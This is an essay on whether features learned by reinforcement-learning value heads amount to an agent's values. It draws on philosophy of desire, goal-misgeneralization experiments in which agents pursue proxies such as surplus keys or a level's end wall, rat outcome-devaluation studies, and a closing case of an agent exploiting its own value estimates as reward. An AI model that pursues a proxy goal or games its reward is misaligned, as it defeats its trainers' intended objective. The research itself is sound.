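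### Whether features are motivating reasons

Salience might make a feature one of the agent's reasons even if it doesn't make it a final end. Dietrich and List define a motivating reason as a proposition that may affect an agent's preference for an option if it is true of that option. This definition is fairly undemanding, since the agent needn't have conscious access to its weighing relation, which may be no more than a disposition to prefer some combinations of reasons to others. The reason also needn't be a good one. Dietrich and List contrast motivating reasons with normative reasons, which bear on what the agent ought to prefer, so an overrated key can be a motivating reason for taking it.

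The argument for calling features final ends is strongest when estimates select the actions, as in Q-learning. In the earlier example, a higher weight for "key within reach" made the agent take the key instead of the coin. A preference for the key over the coin would describe that choice, but features help to explain it. Dietrich and List make the same criticism of ordinary choice theory. If someone asks a teacher why she didn't go into banking, "I preferred teaching" is not an informative answer. Properties also help to predict choices among new options, because familiar properties can occur in new combinations. An observer could use the weight for the light to predict that the agent would switch on the light beside a shut chest, even if it had never had the chance to do so.

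List's realism about mental states adds to this argument. In his interview with Herfeld, *In Favor of Mentalism in Economics*, he rejects the view that preferences merely summarize choices. If a preference for apples over oranges were only a tendency to choose apples, it couldn't explain that tendency, just as gravity couldn't explain why objects attract each other if it were only the fact that they do. He thinks people should accept the existence of whatever their best-confirmed theories refer to, while remembering that those theories may turn out to be wrong. He also thinks a theory can be about more than the evidence for it, as when archaeologists draw conclusions about religion and politics from pots and pans.

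Researchers have better evidence about a network's features than human choices give about preferences, because they can read the features and weights directly, change one, and watch what the agent does. If unobservable preferences are real because they explain human choices, it seems arbitrary to deny the same status to a quantity that researchers can measure inside a network and that demonstrably changes the network's choices.

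One good objection, though, is that List's realism depends on the theory being needed. He expects that explanations of human behaviour will always have to mention mental states, but two multiplications and a few additions completely explain a small value head's output, and calling the key a reason adds nothing to that explanation. The objection is weaker for large networks, where a description in terms of a few properties might let us predict choices that nobody could work out from billions of weights, though this would have to be tested for each network.

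Dietrich and List hold that an observer can infer which properties are salient to an agent only after seeing its choices. Inferring an agent's reasons from the value head's weights reverses this method, and a weight can be large without affecting any choice. A trained PPO agent with a separate critic doesn't use its value head to choose actions, so the head's features can't be motivating reasons for those actions, even if they exactly match the features of a Q-learning network. Even in Q-learning, a feature that raises every action's estimate equally gives no reason to choose one action over another.

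Finally, realism about mental states doesn't determine which mental state a feature belongs to. The light's weight might be part of a belief that a shining light means more reward to come, or part of a preference for lights. Both would be real and would lead the agent to switch on the light. In Q-learning agents, "motivating reason" is a reasonable name for a feature that changes which action has the highest estimate, but it applies equally whether the agent wants the light or has merely mistaken it for a sign of an open chest.

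## Whether the way an agent divides up the world is part of what it values

In Dietrich and List's theory, a person's preferences depend on both which properties are salient to them and how they weigh those properties. Theories that explain valuing through reinforcement learning usually consider only the weighing, and locate an agent's values in the numbers it assigns to things. Sara Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that some of a person's values lie in which distinctions they draw. If the same is true of a network, a feature might be part of what an agent values even if the value head gives it zero weight.

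### Values as reward and value signals

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder holds that an organism desires something when it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. On his view, action and pleasure usually accompany a desire but aren't essential to it, so even a creature that couldn't move or feel could have desires. In the key-and-chest task, the reward comes from the open chest, so the agent would desire an open chest and treat the key as a means. This reading assumes that the reward rule is part of the agent, as a person's reward system is part of the person. In most trained systems, the rule is in the trainers' code, outside the network.

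Schroeder later developed the theory with Nomy Arpaly. In their version, people desire whatever their reward system treats as a reward when it arrives. Pober (2024) objects to this version in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*. One of his examples is Homer, who buys a candy bar he loved as a child, salivates as he unwraps it, and finds it much too sweet. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, Homer didn't desire the candy bar, but Pober thinks he plainly did. Pober instead identifies desires with the reward that the system expects. His main argument is that a desire has to move someone to get a thing before they have it, and the reward for getting it comes too late to do that.

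The two theories differ on overestimates. In addiction, the reward system predicts more reward from a drug than the drug delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder treat the excess as a force added to the addict's desire, while Pober's theory treats it as part of the desire. By analogy, if an agent estimates 1.2 for a coin that gives 0.92, the extra 0.28 is either an error that influences the agent in addition to its desire for the coin or part of that desire.

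Pober's theory puts desires in the part of the system that most resembles a value head, so Pober has to explain how a prediction can be a desire. Arpaly and Schroeder object that predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content but differ in what a person should do with them. Someone who believes that tomorrow will be sunny should give up the belief if it rains, while someone who wants it to be sunny should use a weather machine if they have one. By this standard, an estimate works like a belief if trainers only check it against returns, and partly like a desire if it is also used to select actions.

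Seth Herd (2023), in *Human preferences as RL critic values*, makes a similar proposal with AI safety in mind. When a mouse learns that a red light always precedes food, its dopamine system starts to respond to the light. Herd suggests that a person's concept of freedom triggers the same kind of response, and that valuing freedom consists in this response. Passing subgoals, such as writing one function of a program, would differ from values only in how much value the critic assigns them and in which contexts. Herd sees no clear line between subgoals and final goals, and therefore thinks letting an AI system choose its own subgoals is dangerous. The proposal is attractive because developers might edit a system's values directly, by prompting it to think about human flourishing and then raising the critic's weights on the active concepts.

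One commenter objects that heroin would greatly excite their reward system, yet they don't want any. The commenter thinks this lack of interest is stored in the actor, as a result of all its past training by the critic. Herd answers that the critic still controls behavior, because it trained the actor and scores the outcomes people imagine when they plan, including withdrawal. The second reason is stronger than the first. A tree search does use the value head to evaluate imagined positions, but having trained the actor doesn't keep the critic in control, since a PPO policy can run after someone has deleted its critic.

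As Herd acknowledges, the best evidence that brains work this way comes from animals predicting food a few seconds ahead. Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, dispute that any part of the brain has the function of encoding value. Even reward is hard to identify in animals, because nothing in nature gives them points as a video game does. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, argue that an animal receives only sensations, such as a taste or warmth, and has to infer their value. They suggest that reward is progress toward internal set points, such as a level of hydration or financial security.

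De Font-Reaulx treats reward signals as evidence about a further quantity, basic value, much as signals from the retina are evidence about distance. All motivation would then aim at expected basic value, so he concludes that nothing has final or instrumental value full stop. Standard reinforcement learning is a special case in which the signal and the target are the same number.

Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, keeps the distinction between reward and value but gives both a larger role. She argues that the mind constantly and unconsciously attributes reward and value to things, and that these attributions guide perception and attention as well as action. For example, when each eye sees a different image, people are more likely to perceive the one they associate with a reward.

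Aronowitz represents such views with a "simple reward theory", in which valuing something means experiencing reward in situations connected with its existence or well-being. She also mentions a variant that uses estimated values instead of rewards, and more sophisticated related theories by Schroeder and Haas. Her objection applies to any theory that locates values only in explicit signals such as reward or estimated value.

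### Masha's question about lunch

Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household, sincerely followed its laws, and later became an atheist. Her thoughts, feelings, speech and choices are now secular. But she still separates Shabbat from the rest of the week when she plans, counts days from sunset, and asks herself at lunch whether to have meat or dairy. Aronowitz argues that Masha still partly values her former religious life, because it survives in her *state space*, the set of categories for situations and actions that she uses in planning.

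People can set up the same decision in many ways. Someone planning tomorrow can ask whether to work or relax, or whether to stay home or go out. Even in tic-tac-toe, an experienced player might track the overall score as well as the board, because players take more risks when they are ahead. A beginner might watch for the opponent's winces. These choices matter only for agents with limited time and memory, and Aronowitz doesn't extend her argument to ideal agents. In Jeffrey's theory, for instance, dividing up a proposition differently never changes its desirability.

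Her argument depends on two claims about human state spaces. The first, *informational divergence*, is that they contain information about a person's values that nobody could derive from that person's current reward signals. The second, *causal divergence*, is that this extra information has intelligible causes, such as the person's history or culture, and isn't random.

Much of her evidence comes from research on how people divide experience into events. Gerwien and von Stutterheim showed videos to French and German speakers, who pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, and French also tends to use a new verb at such points. Other boundaries are common to nearly everyone, such as the one between indoors and outdoors, and some depend on the individual, such as a moment of surprise.

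These findings are good evidence that current reward doesn't determine how people divide up events. They are weaker evidence about values, since the finding about French speakers doesn't suggest that they care more about turning corners. Aronowitz needs cases like Masha's to support the claim about values, and she knows of no study that has looked for past values in people's present state spaces. Research has found that people store event boundaries in memory and that stored memories often update slowly, so she infers that past values persist in state spaces. Persistence would also make sense for an agent with limited resources. Building a new state space after every change of mind takes effort, the agent would have to translate everything it had learned under the old one, and the old values might return.

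### When a state space only reflects reward

The opposing view, which Aronowitz calls *mere reflection*, is that state spaces are evidence about an agent's values without being part of them. She accepts this view for some artificial agents. Her example is an agent built to escape from hedge mazes, whose designer first fixes the reward, with a small penalty for time, and then chooses a state space to suit it. The designer can compare candidates by calculating the value of each representation c:

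VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here U(π_c) is the expected utility of the best plan the agent can make using c, and C(c) measures how much computation using c takes. Aronowitz takes this approach from research by Mark Ho and colleagues on how people simplify problems when they plan.

Suppose the chest in the key-and-chest task is welded shut in half of the episodes, and the agent can take a coin worth 0.5 instead of the key. From the start of an episode, going for the key yields 0.81 if the chest works and 0 if it doesn't, while going for the coin yields 0.45. The agent loses 0.05 for each distinction it tracks.

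| Distinction the agent draws | Best plan | Utility | Cost | Value of the representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always take the coin | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Working or welded chest | Take the key if the chest works, otherwise the coin | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Red or blue floor | Always take the coin | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The designer should therefore have the agent track welds and ignore the floor. Tracking welds would be a waste if the reward came only from coins, so an observer who found the agent tracking them could infer that its reward probably involved chests. Aronowitz makes the same point with three agents in a maze. One trims hedges and has to represent their height, another clears obstacles and has to represent the weight of objects, and the third finds the way out and needs little more than a floor plan. An observer could probably tell each agent's job from its state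 space.

But in all three agents the reward came first, and the reward, the facts about the mazes and the agent's limits together predict the state space as well as anything could. Aronowitz agrees that such an agent's values are found only in the reward signal.

Aronowitz argues that human state spaces are different because they have causes other than reward, and those causes help to predict them in a way that makes sense. The last condition excludes arbitrary cases, such as someone using a nursery rhyme to pick between two equally good state spaces. The rhyme helps to predict the choice but has no meaningful connection with it. She concludes that where these conditions hold, the value information in a state space is part of the cognitive basis of valuing, a thesis she calls *partial constitution*. Masha is therefore ambivalent. In one sense she doesn't care whether she mixes meat and dairy,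 and in another sense she still cares.

### Refitted and leftover features

Aronowitz doesn't apply her test to the learned features of a value head, so any verdict about them is an inference from her argument. The easiest case is a network that trainers keep fitting to one reward. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes this kind of training as a simple-minded demon that edits an agent's desires whenever they disagree with the reward signal, for example when an outcome with 10 points of desire brings a reward of −5. The features of such a network resemble the maze agent's state space. By Aronowitz's standard they merely reflect the reward, so her argument doesn't support treating them as ends in their own right.

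Features left over from earlier training are more like Masha's categories. If trainers first reward open chests and then reward only coins, the chest's contribution to the value estimate should fall to zero. In Lyle and Rowland's idealised model, if the chest feature starts at 1 and its weight at 0.10, the weight falls to 0 while the feature falls only to about 0.995. The value loss then stops changing the feature, because its weight is zero. The network still distinguishes open chests from shut ones because trainers used to reward open chests.

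The maze agent's designer would have removed a distinction that was no longer worth keeping, but the value loss has no term like C(c), so training on it corrects only prediction errors. A penalty on large weights would add such a term and might eventually erase the feature. As with the overrated key, the result depends on scale. With a starting weight of 1 and a feature of 0.10, the feature would have disappeared instead.

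Other features never depended on the agent's reward. When a network learns to predict random signals as a side task, the features it learns are like the choice made with a nursery rhyme. But a side task can also be to predict the return under a different reward function, such as one that rewards getting keys. Features learned from that task have a clear cause, and an observer could use them to work out that someone had rewarded keys. Under Aronowitz's conditions, keys might then seem to be part of what the agent values, even if it has never made a special effort to get one.

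Aronowitz can avoid this result because a state space contains only the distinctions an agent uses in planning. Someone can have the concept of jai alai, a ball game, without ever considering whether to play it. A feature that doesn't affect the agent's choices is therefore not part of its state space. However, this also excludes the leftover chest feature if every later layer gives it zero weight. If the policy head still reads the feature, the agent may keep seeking chests, much as some maze agents retain preferences from an earlier stage of training. But then the policy's weights explain its behaviour, and a theory of explicit values could include those weights.

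### Whether a leftover distinction is only a habit

Masha's question might be just a habit of attention. People who have moved house sometimes reach for a light switch where the old one was, without caring about that part of the wall. Aronowitz doesn't discuss the objection in this form, but the last third of her paper contains an answer. She allows that a distinction can begin as a habit, but argues that it can still be part of what someone values.

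One of her reasons comes from Seidman's *Caring and the Boundary-Driven Structure of Practical Deliberation* (2008). Caring about someone partly means attending to them and their interests, and attending well requires drawing the right distinctions. But even if caring requires attention, attention may not be enough for caring. Seidman also relies on the assumption that no single scale of value measures every choice when he claims that narrow framing is part of being reasonable. An agent trained on one reward does have such a scale, so its narrow framing could be just a useful shortcut.

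Masha's question doesn't count as a desire on T. M. Scanlon's theory, even though that theory is also based on attention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon holds that someone desires a thing if the thought of it keeps occurring to them in a favourable light, but Masha's question doesn't present meat, dairy or keeping them apart as good.

Aronowitz also argues that the way people divide up their options affects whether they get what they want. In one example, Hamza always picks the option that seems best for birds. When he buys windows, he sorts them into single-pane and double-pane and chooses double-pane, which is slightly safer for birds on average. He knows that a visible coating matters much more, but doesn't think to sort them by coating. On a simple reward theory, Hamza fully values birds but plans badly. If he keeps making such mistakes, Aronowitz would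 call him ambivalent. He could become consistent either by changing his categories or by caring less about birds.

Aronowitz's case of Zaid is closest to the objection. Zaid doesn't care about birds, but his brother does, and Zaid spends so much time with him that he starts dividing up the world the same way out of habit. Aronowitz holds that this gives Zaid a reason, though not necessarily a decisive one, to start caring about birds, because it is better to have coherent values. She isn't sure this is intuitive. She defends it as a first step toward explaining how people can improve their values, since a theory that requires only coherent rewards gives no grounds for criticizing rewards that are already coherent.

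Zaid's case can't answer the objection by itself. If his habit isn't already a value, he can coherently have it without caring about birds. The habit gives him a reason to care only if partial constitution is true, which is the point in dispute.

Masha's habit of sorting food into meat and dairy can change what she eats, as Aronowitz notes, even though she gives the religious rule behind it no weight. Suppose she rates four dinners purely by taste: chicken curry 10, roast beef 4, cheese pizza 8 and paneer curry 7. She picks the category with the higher average, then the best dish in it. The averages are 7 for meat and 7.5 for dairy, so she has pizza. If she had asked "spicy or mild?" instead, the averages would have been 8.5 and 6, and she would have had the chicken curry.

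But this effect doesn't favour the old rule, since a different menu could just as easily lead her to meat. The rule has a more direct effect on dishes that fit neither category. If Masha thinks of every dinner as either meat or dairy, a cheeseburger may never occur to her, and she will keep the rule without meaning to. Offering her one would help show whether she also cares about the rule. If she eats it happily, the rule was affecting only which options she considered. If she accepts a worse dinner to avoid it, she still gives the rule some weight, and a theory of explicit values can account for that.

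Researchers could run a similar test on a network by offering the agent an option that its old categories left out and measuring how much return the agent gives up to avoid that option. In most reinforcement learning systems, the designers fix the list of actions, so an old way of dividing up the world can't hide an action completely. It can still make different situations look the same, as it did for the head with no feature for the weld.

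Such systems also lack the route to new values that Aronowitz describes. She thinks people can learn what to value when distinctions they have picked up lead them to revise their explicit values, as Zaid might. When trainers fix the reward in code, a leftover feature can't change it, and further value training only fits the network's estimates to that reward.

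## What agents do when a feature and the reward separate

An agent that values "key held" only as a route to reward should stop collecting keys once it has had a chance to learn that they no longer lead to reward, while an agent that wants keys for their own sake should keep collecting them. Researchers have run versions of this test on trained networks and animals. What a result shows depends mostly on what the agent could have learned before the test, and how.

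### One weight after the reward stops

Take a value head with a single weight, 0.90 on "key held", and suppose someone welds the chest shut. Every episode in which the agent takes the key now has a return of 0. With a step size of 0.1, each failure changes the weight by 0.1 × (0 − weight), so 90% of it survives. After n failures, the weight is

0.90 × 0.9ⁿ

After seven failures, it falls to 0.43, about 48% of its original size. It falls below 10% after 22 failures and below 1% after 44. With a step size of 0.01, 93% would remain after seven failures. If training has stopped, all of it remains, however often the agent finds the chest shut.

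The weight can also stop falling while training continues. Suppose the agent always moves to the state with the highest estimate, and it can take a coin worth 0.45 instead of the key. It takes the key seven times without reward, then switches to the coin. Because it no longer holds the key, the weight stays at 0.43. If someone removes the coin a thousand episodes later, the agent goes back to the key. It does so because it stopped testing its estimate, though this might look like a lasting attachment to keys.

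Persistence in a frozen network is therefore weak evidence of a final end. An agent that wants keys for their own sake would keep collecting them, but so would an agent that wants only reward and can't learn that keys no longer bring it. Some frozen networks can still adapt, like the one with a memory that switched levers when the rewards moved. Persistence in those networks would be stronger evidence.

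Continued training has the opposite problem, because it would also remove a final end stored in the weights. The most informative test would let the agent find out that keys have become useless without training away its tendency to collect them.

### Surplus keys and the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* was the first paper to demonstrate agents that keep their skills in a new setting but use them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues used PPO to train agents on video games with automatically generated levels, typically for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. They then tested the agents, without further training, on levels that separated the reward from a feature that had always accompanied it in training.

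In one version of the keys-and-chests task, the training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless and collecting them delayed the reward.

The training mazes help explain this. With four keys and eight chests, every key opens another chest, but with eight keys and four chests, the last four keys have nothing to open. An agent trained only on the first kind of maze can predict its return well by counting keys, so it has no reason to learn that a key's usefulness depends on how many chests remain. It may therefore have overrated the surplus keys as a means to reward rather than wanting them for their own sake.

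The top right corner of the screen shows the keys that the agent already holds, and occasionally an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them. Neither explanation fits this behaviour. An agent that wanted keys to open chests would have no reason to chase the displayed ones, and an agent that wanted as many keys as possible already had them. The behaviour looks more like a response to the sight of a key.

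Langosco and colleagues' experiments on CoinRun, a platform game, are more directly relevant to value heads because they examined the critic as well as the agent's behaviour. The agent starts on the left and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end. They missed it somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so the coin slightly affected their actions.

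The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin, to find out what it responded to. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of which pixels most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The maps alone would not rule out some influence from the coin.

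Then the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it continued right through it. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back. The policy had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall.

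In PPO, the value head is used only to train the policy, so the two can disagree. Here they disagreed in a place neither had encountered in training, where every episode ended at the coin. Up to the wall, moving right is the same as approaching the wall, and the reward could not have made the policy and value head agree beyond it. The value head's weights would therefore have been a poor guide to what drove this agent's behavior.

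Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell whether misdirected behaviour has a goal. They compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if the agent followed a fixed rule for choosing each move from what is in front of it. In a test on artificial paths through a grid, paths that reliably led to the goal's old position had a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed. The probability was about 7% for paths from an agent that had memorized one route and wandered at random when it started elsewhere.

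The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so it doesn't establish what the CoinRun agents were doing. It also can't distinguish final ends from instrumental ones, because an agent that fetches a key to open a chest also heads for the key's square.

### How rare the separating cases can be

When 2% of the CoinRun training levels had the coin in a random place, agents missed it much less often in the tests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later studied how rare such levels can be before training stops producing agents that pursue the intended goal.

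They prove that ordinary training can leave an agent with the wrong goal if very few training levels separate the intended goal from a proxy, meaning something that usually goes with it. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and only 1% of training levels separate the two. An agent that always pursues the proxy then has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible can therefore produce this agent.

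In the experiments, the proxy and the reward separated in 0.001% to 10% of levels. In two of the three environments, including keys and chests, ordinary training kept producing agents that pursued the proxy until that share reached about 10%. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

They compared this with training on the levels where the agent has the most regret, which is the gap between its return and the best possible return. An agent that runs to the corner when the cheese is somewhere else has high regret, so this method gives it more of those mazes. In the cheese-in-the-corner environment, every version of the method trained agents to go to the cheese when only 1% of levels had it outside the corner. Versions that could only repeat levels they had already sampled still failed when such levels were rarer than that. In keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training.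 It estimated the best possible return from the agent's own past results, which were a poor guide in levels where the agent had rarely done well.

These results qualify the earlier point that imperfect correlations push weight toward whatever earns the reward. Suppose the light in the earlier example has the full weight of 0.10 that belongs to the open chest, and it shines over a shut chest in one episode in a hundred. The value estimate is off by 0.10 in those episodes, which adds 0.01 × 0.10² = 0.0001 to the average squared error. Training would eventually remove this error, but a trainer could easily stop before then. An agent may prefer a corner or a light only because that feature and the reward rarely separated during its training.

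### Preferences left over from an earlier goal

All of these agents had a single goal in training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) changed the goal partway through training to see which preferences would persist. They trained agents with PPO in 8 × 8 mazes, each containing a goal object with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave a penalty of 0.1.

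Three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring) made 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red or black goals. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all. Agents that also trained with a distractor, a second object that gave no reward, brought the total to 298.

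After training, each agent was tested in mazes containing two objects, with 100 episodes for each possible pair. The test added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 pairs. The researchers recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it ran out of time.

Agents' choices between unfamiliar objects followed a pattern, though nothing in training required one. Brown and Young scored each object with the Elo system, which is used to rank chess players. A 200-point lead means a 76% chance that the agent chooses the higher-scoring object. They calculated the scores from three quarters of each agent's pairings and used those scores to predict its choices in the rest. Across all agents, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of cases, excluding near-ties.

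One number per object therefore describes most of what these agents did. This is evidence that they weren't following unrelated rules, but it doesn't show that the objects were final ends, because a carpenter might choose among tools just as consistently while valuing them only as means.

Some features of a goal attracted agents more than others. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects to other diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least effect.

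The earlier study by Langosco and colleagues found the opposite preference in a different maze game. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. As with the chest and the light, the reward doesn't favour either colour or shape, and the agent's preference depends on details such as the network's design and how the game draws its objects.

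Agents also kept preferences from the first stage after the second. One agent learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses. It ended up attracted to crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on red crosses. Brown and Young checked this across all the two-stage agents by comparing those that had met a feature only in the first stage with otherwise similar agents whose first goal had a different feature. Scores for the feature were much higher in the first group, whether or not the two goals had something else in common.

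When the goals shared a feature, the first stage also affected what the agent learned in the second. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red even more in the second stage, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model in which an object's attraction is the sum of the weights of its features. Training on a goal raises the weights of that goal's features until their sum is high enough. In a simplified version, every weight starts at 0, all features are equally easy to learn, and training stops when the goal's total reaches 1:

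| Feature | Red cross only | Blue diamond, then red cross | Red diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last column, the agent begins the second stage with a weight of 0.50 on red, so it already values a red cross at half of the final 1. Training makes up the difference by adding 0.25 each to the weights on red and cross. The weight on diamond stays at 0.50 because the second goal doesn't have that feature. The agent would therefore prefer a red diamond, valued at 1.25, to the red cross it had just learned to reach, valued at 1.

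The full model lets some features gain weight faster than others and training on one feature raise or lower another's weight. With one set of 57 parameters for all 298 agents, it correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairings that weren't near-ties. A version that used only the most recent goal was correct in 77.28%, so earlier training also affected preferences. A version that ignored the order of the two goals did almost as well as the full model, at 87.10%.

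A value head might divide its weight in a similar way, because it also learns by correcting an error, and a feature that already predicts the return leaves little error for a new feature to correct. But Brown and Young measured behaviour, not the value head's weights. Their agents' value heads shared layers with the policy, but the policy chose the actions. The value head may have stopped responding to blue diamonds while the policy kept steering the agent towards them, or the reverse. Brown and Young also trained only one agent per sequence of goals, although the many similar sequences partly make up for this.

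A more serious limit is that the second stage may never have tested the old preference. In the persistence experiments, the second-stage mazes contained only the new goal. An agent that had learned to reach blue diamonds met none while it was learning to reach red crosses, so it never found that blue diamonds no longer brought reward. Even if it wanted them only as a means to reward, it had no reason to stop wanting them.

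This makes the agent's preference different from Masha's distinctions between meat and dairy, which she keeps despite having rejected the beliefs behind them. The agent is more like someone who returns home after years abroad and walks to a shop that has closed.

A better test would put blue diamonds into the second-stage mazes as distractors, so that going to one would waste steps and earn nothing. In Brown and Young's model, such training also lowers the weights of the distractor's features, and lowers them faster the more often the agent chooses it. If the preference faded, the result would be hard to interpret, because this training would weaken the preference even if it were a final end.

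### Changing what an outcome is worth

Experiments on animals avoid this difficulty by changing how much the animal wants the outcome, without giving it a chance to unlearn the behaviour that produces the outcome. In the standard method, outcome devaluation, an experimenter trains an animal to work for a food, lets it eat that food until it has had enough, and then gives it the chance to work for the food again.

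In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats learned two actions, each of which earned a different kind of pellet. They then had an hour to eat as much as they wanted of one kind, up to 15 grams. In the ten-minute test that followed, both actions were available but neither produced food, so a rat couldn't find out that it no longer enjoyed a pellet by earning one. To choose well, it had to combine its knowledge of which action produced which pellet with how much it now valued each kind.

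*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports an experiment with two flavours of a nutritional drink. Mice with limited training pressed a lever less after 45 minutes of access to the flavour they had been earning than after 45 minutes with the other flavour. General fullness can't explain the difference, because the mice drank similar amounts in both conditions.

These mice had not pressed the lever without reward between training and the test, so no failures had lowered its learned value. If they had relied on a stored estimate like the value head's 0.90, they would have pressed as much as before. They pressed less, which is good evidence that the lever was a means to the drink.

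When an animal keeps pressing the lever in such a test, researchers usually call the behaviour a habit, meaning that the animal acts without taking the consequences into account. They don't usually conclude that it has come to want lever-pressing for its own sake. An agent that gathers surplus keys can be interpreted the same way.

An animal can also keep doing something that is purely a means because it hasn't yet learned that the end has lost its value. Dayan's *Motivated Reinforcement Learning* discusses an experiment by Balleine and colleagues in which hungry rats learned to perform two actions in a row to get a food pellet. When the rats were full, they performed the second action much less but the first as often as hungry rats did. Rats that had previously eaten the pellets while full cut back on the first action as well. Apparently, the rats had to learn from experience that the pellets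 weren't worth having on a full stomach before they would cut back on the first action.

*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes a similar result. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When they were later thirsty, they pressed the lever more often than they pulled the chain only if they had drunk sugar water while thirsty before.

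In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with a metal lever that slid out of the wall while a sound played. Each time the lever appeared, a tube then delivered water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth, whatever the rat did. The rats found the salt water disgusting and learned to turn away from the lever. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing.

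After at least 50 pairings of each kind, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that produce the signals of a severe sodium shortage, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled the salt lever within a few seconds of its first appearance, even though the salt water had always tasted disgusting to them. They were no more attracted to the sugar lever than before and still ignored the third one. When their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever attracted them less, although they hadn't tasted the strong salt water since the day of the shortage.

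A value head trained on these rats' experience would have given the salt lever a negative weight. Adding a "short of sodium" input wouldn't have helped, because it would have been 0 throughout training and its weight would never have changed. Dayan makes the same argument about an earlier salt experiment, saying that a standard learner can treat a bodily need as part of its state, but the need can't affect its behaviour until it has learned what to do in that state.

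Robinson and Berridge propose that the rat recalculates the lever's attraction whenever it meets the lever. Their formula takes the reward the rat remembers and adds the logarithm of κ, a factor that depends on the state of the brain. Normally κ is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and a remembered reward of −1 stays at −1. If a sodium shortage raised κ to 20, the result would be about +2. But the same increase would make the third lever attractive too, so κ has to rise only for things connected with salt. The rat must therefore remember that this lever means a salty taste, as well as how unpleasant the taste used to be, as Robinson and Berridge also conclude.

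*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* suggests why salt-deprived rats changed their behavior at once while thirsty rats had to learn. On this account, a rat's brain makes a general prediction of how well things are going, which works like a critic, and many specific predictions, such as that salt is about to arrive. Innate circuits respond to the specific predictions according to what the body needs, but these predictions fade quickly with delay and distraction. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt followed immediately, whereas a rat that pressed for sugar water still had to walk over to get it.

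This explanation fits the behavior of full rats in a related experiment, which kept pressing a lever that gave them access to food but seldom opened the flap in front of the food. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and the smell of food behind the flap could also explain the difference.

The salt lever shows that a cue's appeal can closely follow an animal's needs even when the cue isn't a means to anything. The lever was only a sign, like the light over the chest, yet the rats nibbled it. Nibbling did nothing to bring the salt, which arrived by itself during training. The fact that salt's appeal changes with bodily need doesn't show that salt was merely a means either, because people who enjoy food for its own sake also lose interest in it when they are full.

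Both findings suggest that an agent can respond to changes in what it wants only if it stores its predictions of what will happen separately from how much those outcomes are worth. One way to do this is Dayan's successor representation, which records how often to expect each future state. In the key-and-chest task, it would record that holding the key leads to 0.9 open chests, after discounting. Multiplying by the chest's reward of 1 gives the key's value of 0.90. If open chests became worth −1, the agent could recalculate that value as −0.90 without any new episodes. A head that stores only the 0.90 doesn't allow this recalculation, so it would still send the agent to the key.

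## Agents that maximize or protect their own value estimates

The value estimates in the key-and-chest task guide action well but would make a bad reward. Suppose an agent with the key can either open the chest or wait. If it moves to the state with the higher estimate, it opens the chest, because 1 is more than 0.90. Suppose instead that a designer uses the same numbers as rewards, so that the agent receives 0.90 for each step it holds the key and 1 for the open chest. Opening the chest immediately returns 0.90 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.80, while waiting forever returns 0.90/(1 − 0.9) = 9, so the agent never opens the chest.

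The key's estimated value of 0.90 already includes the chest's reward, so an agent that collects that value at every step gets credit repeatedly for a chest it leaves shut.

### A small mixture of value and reward

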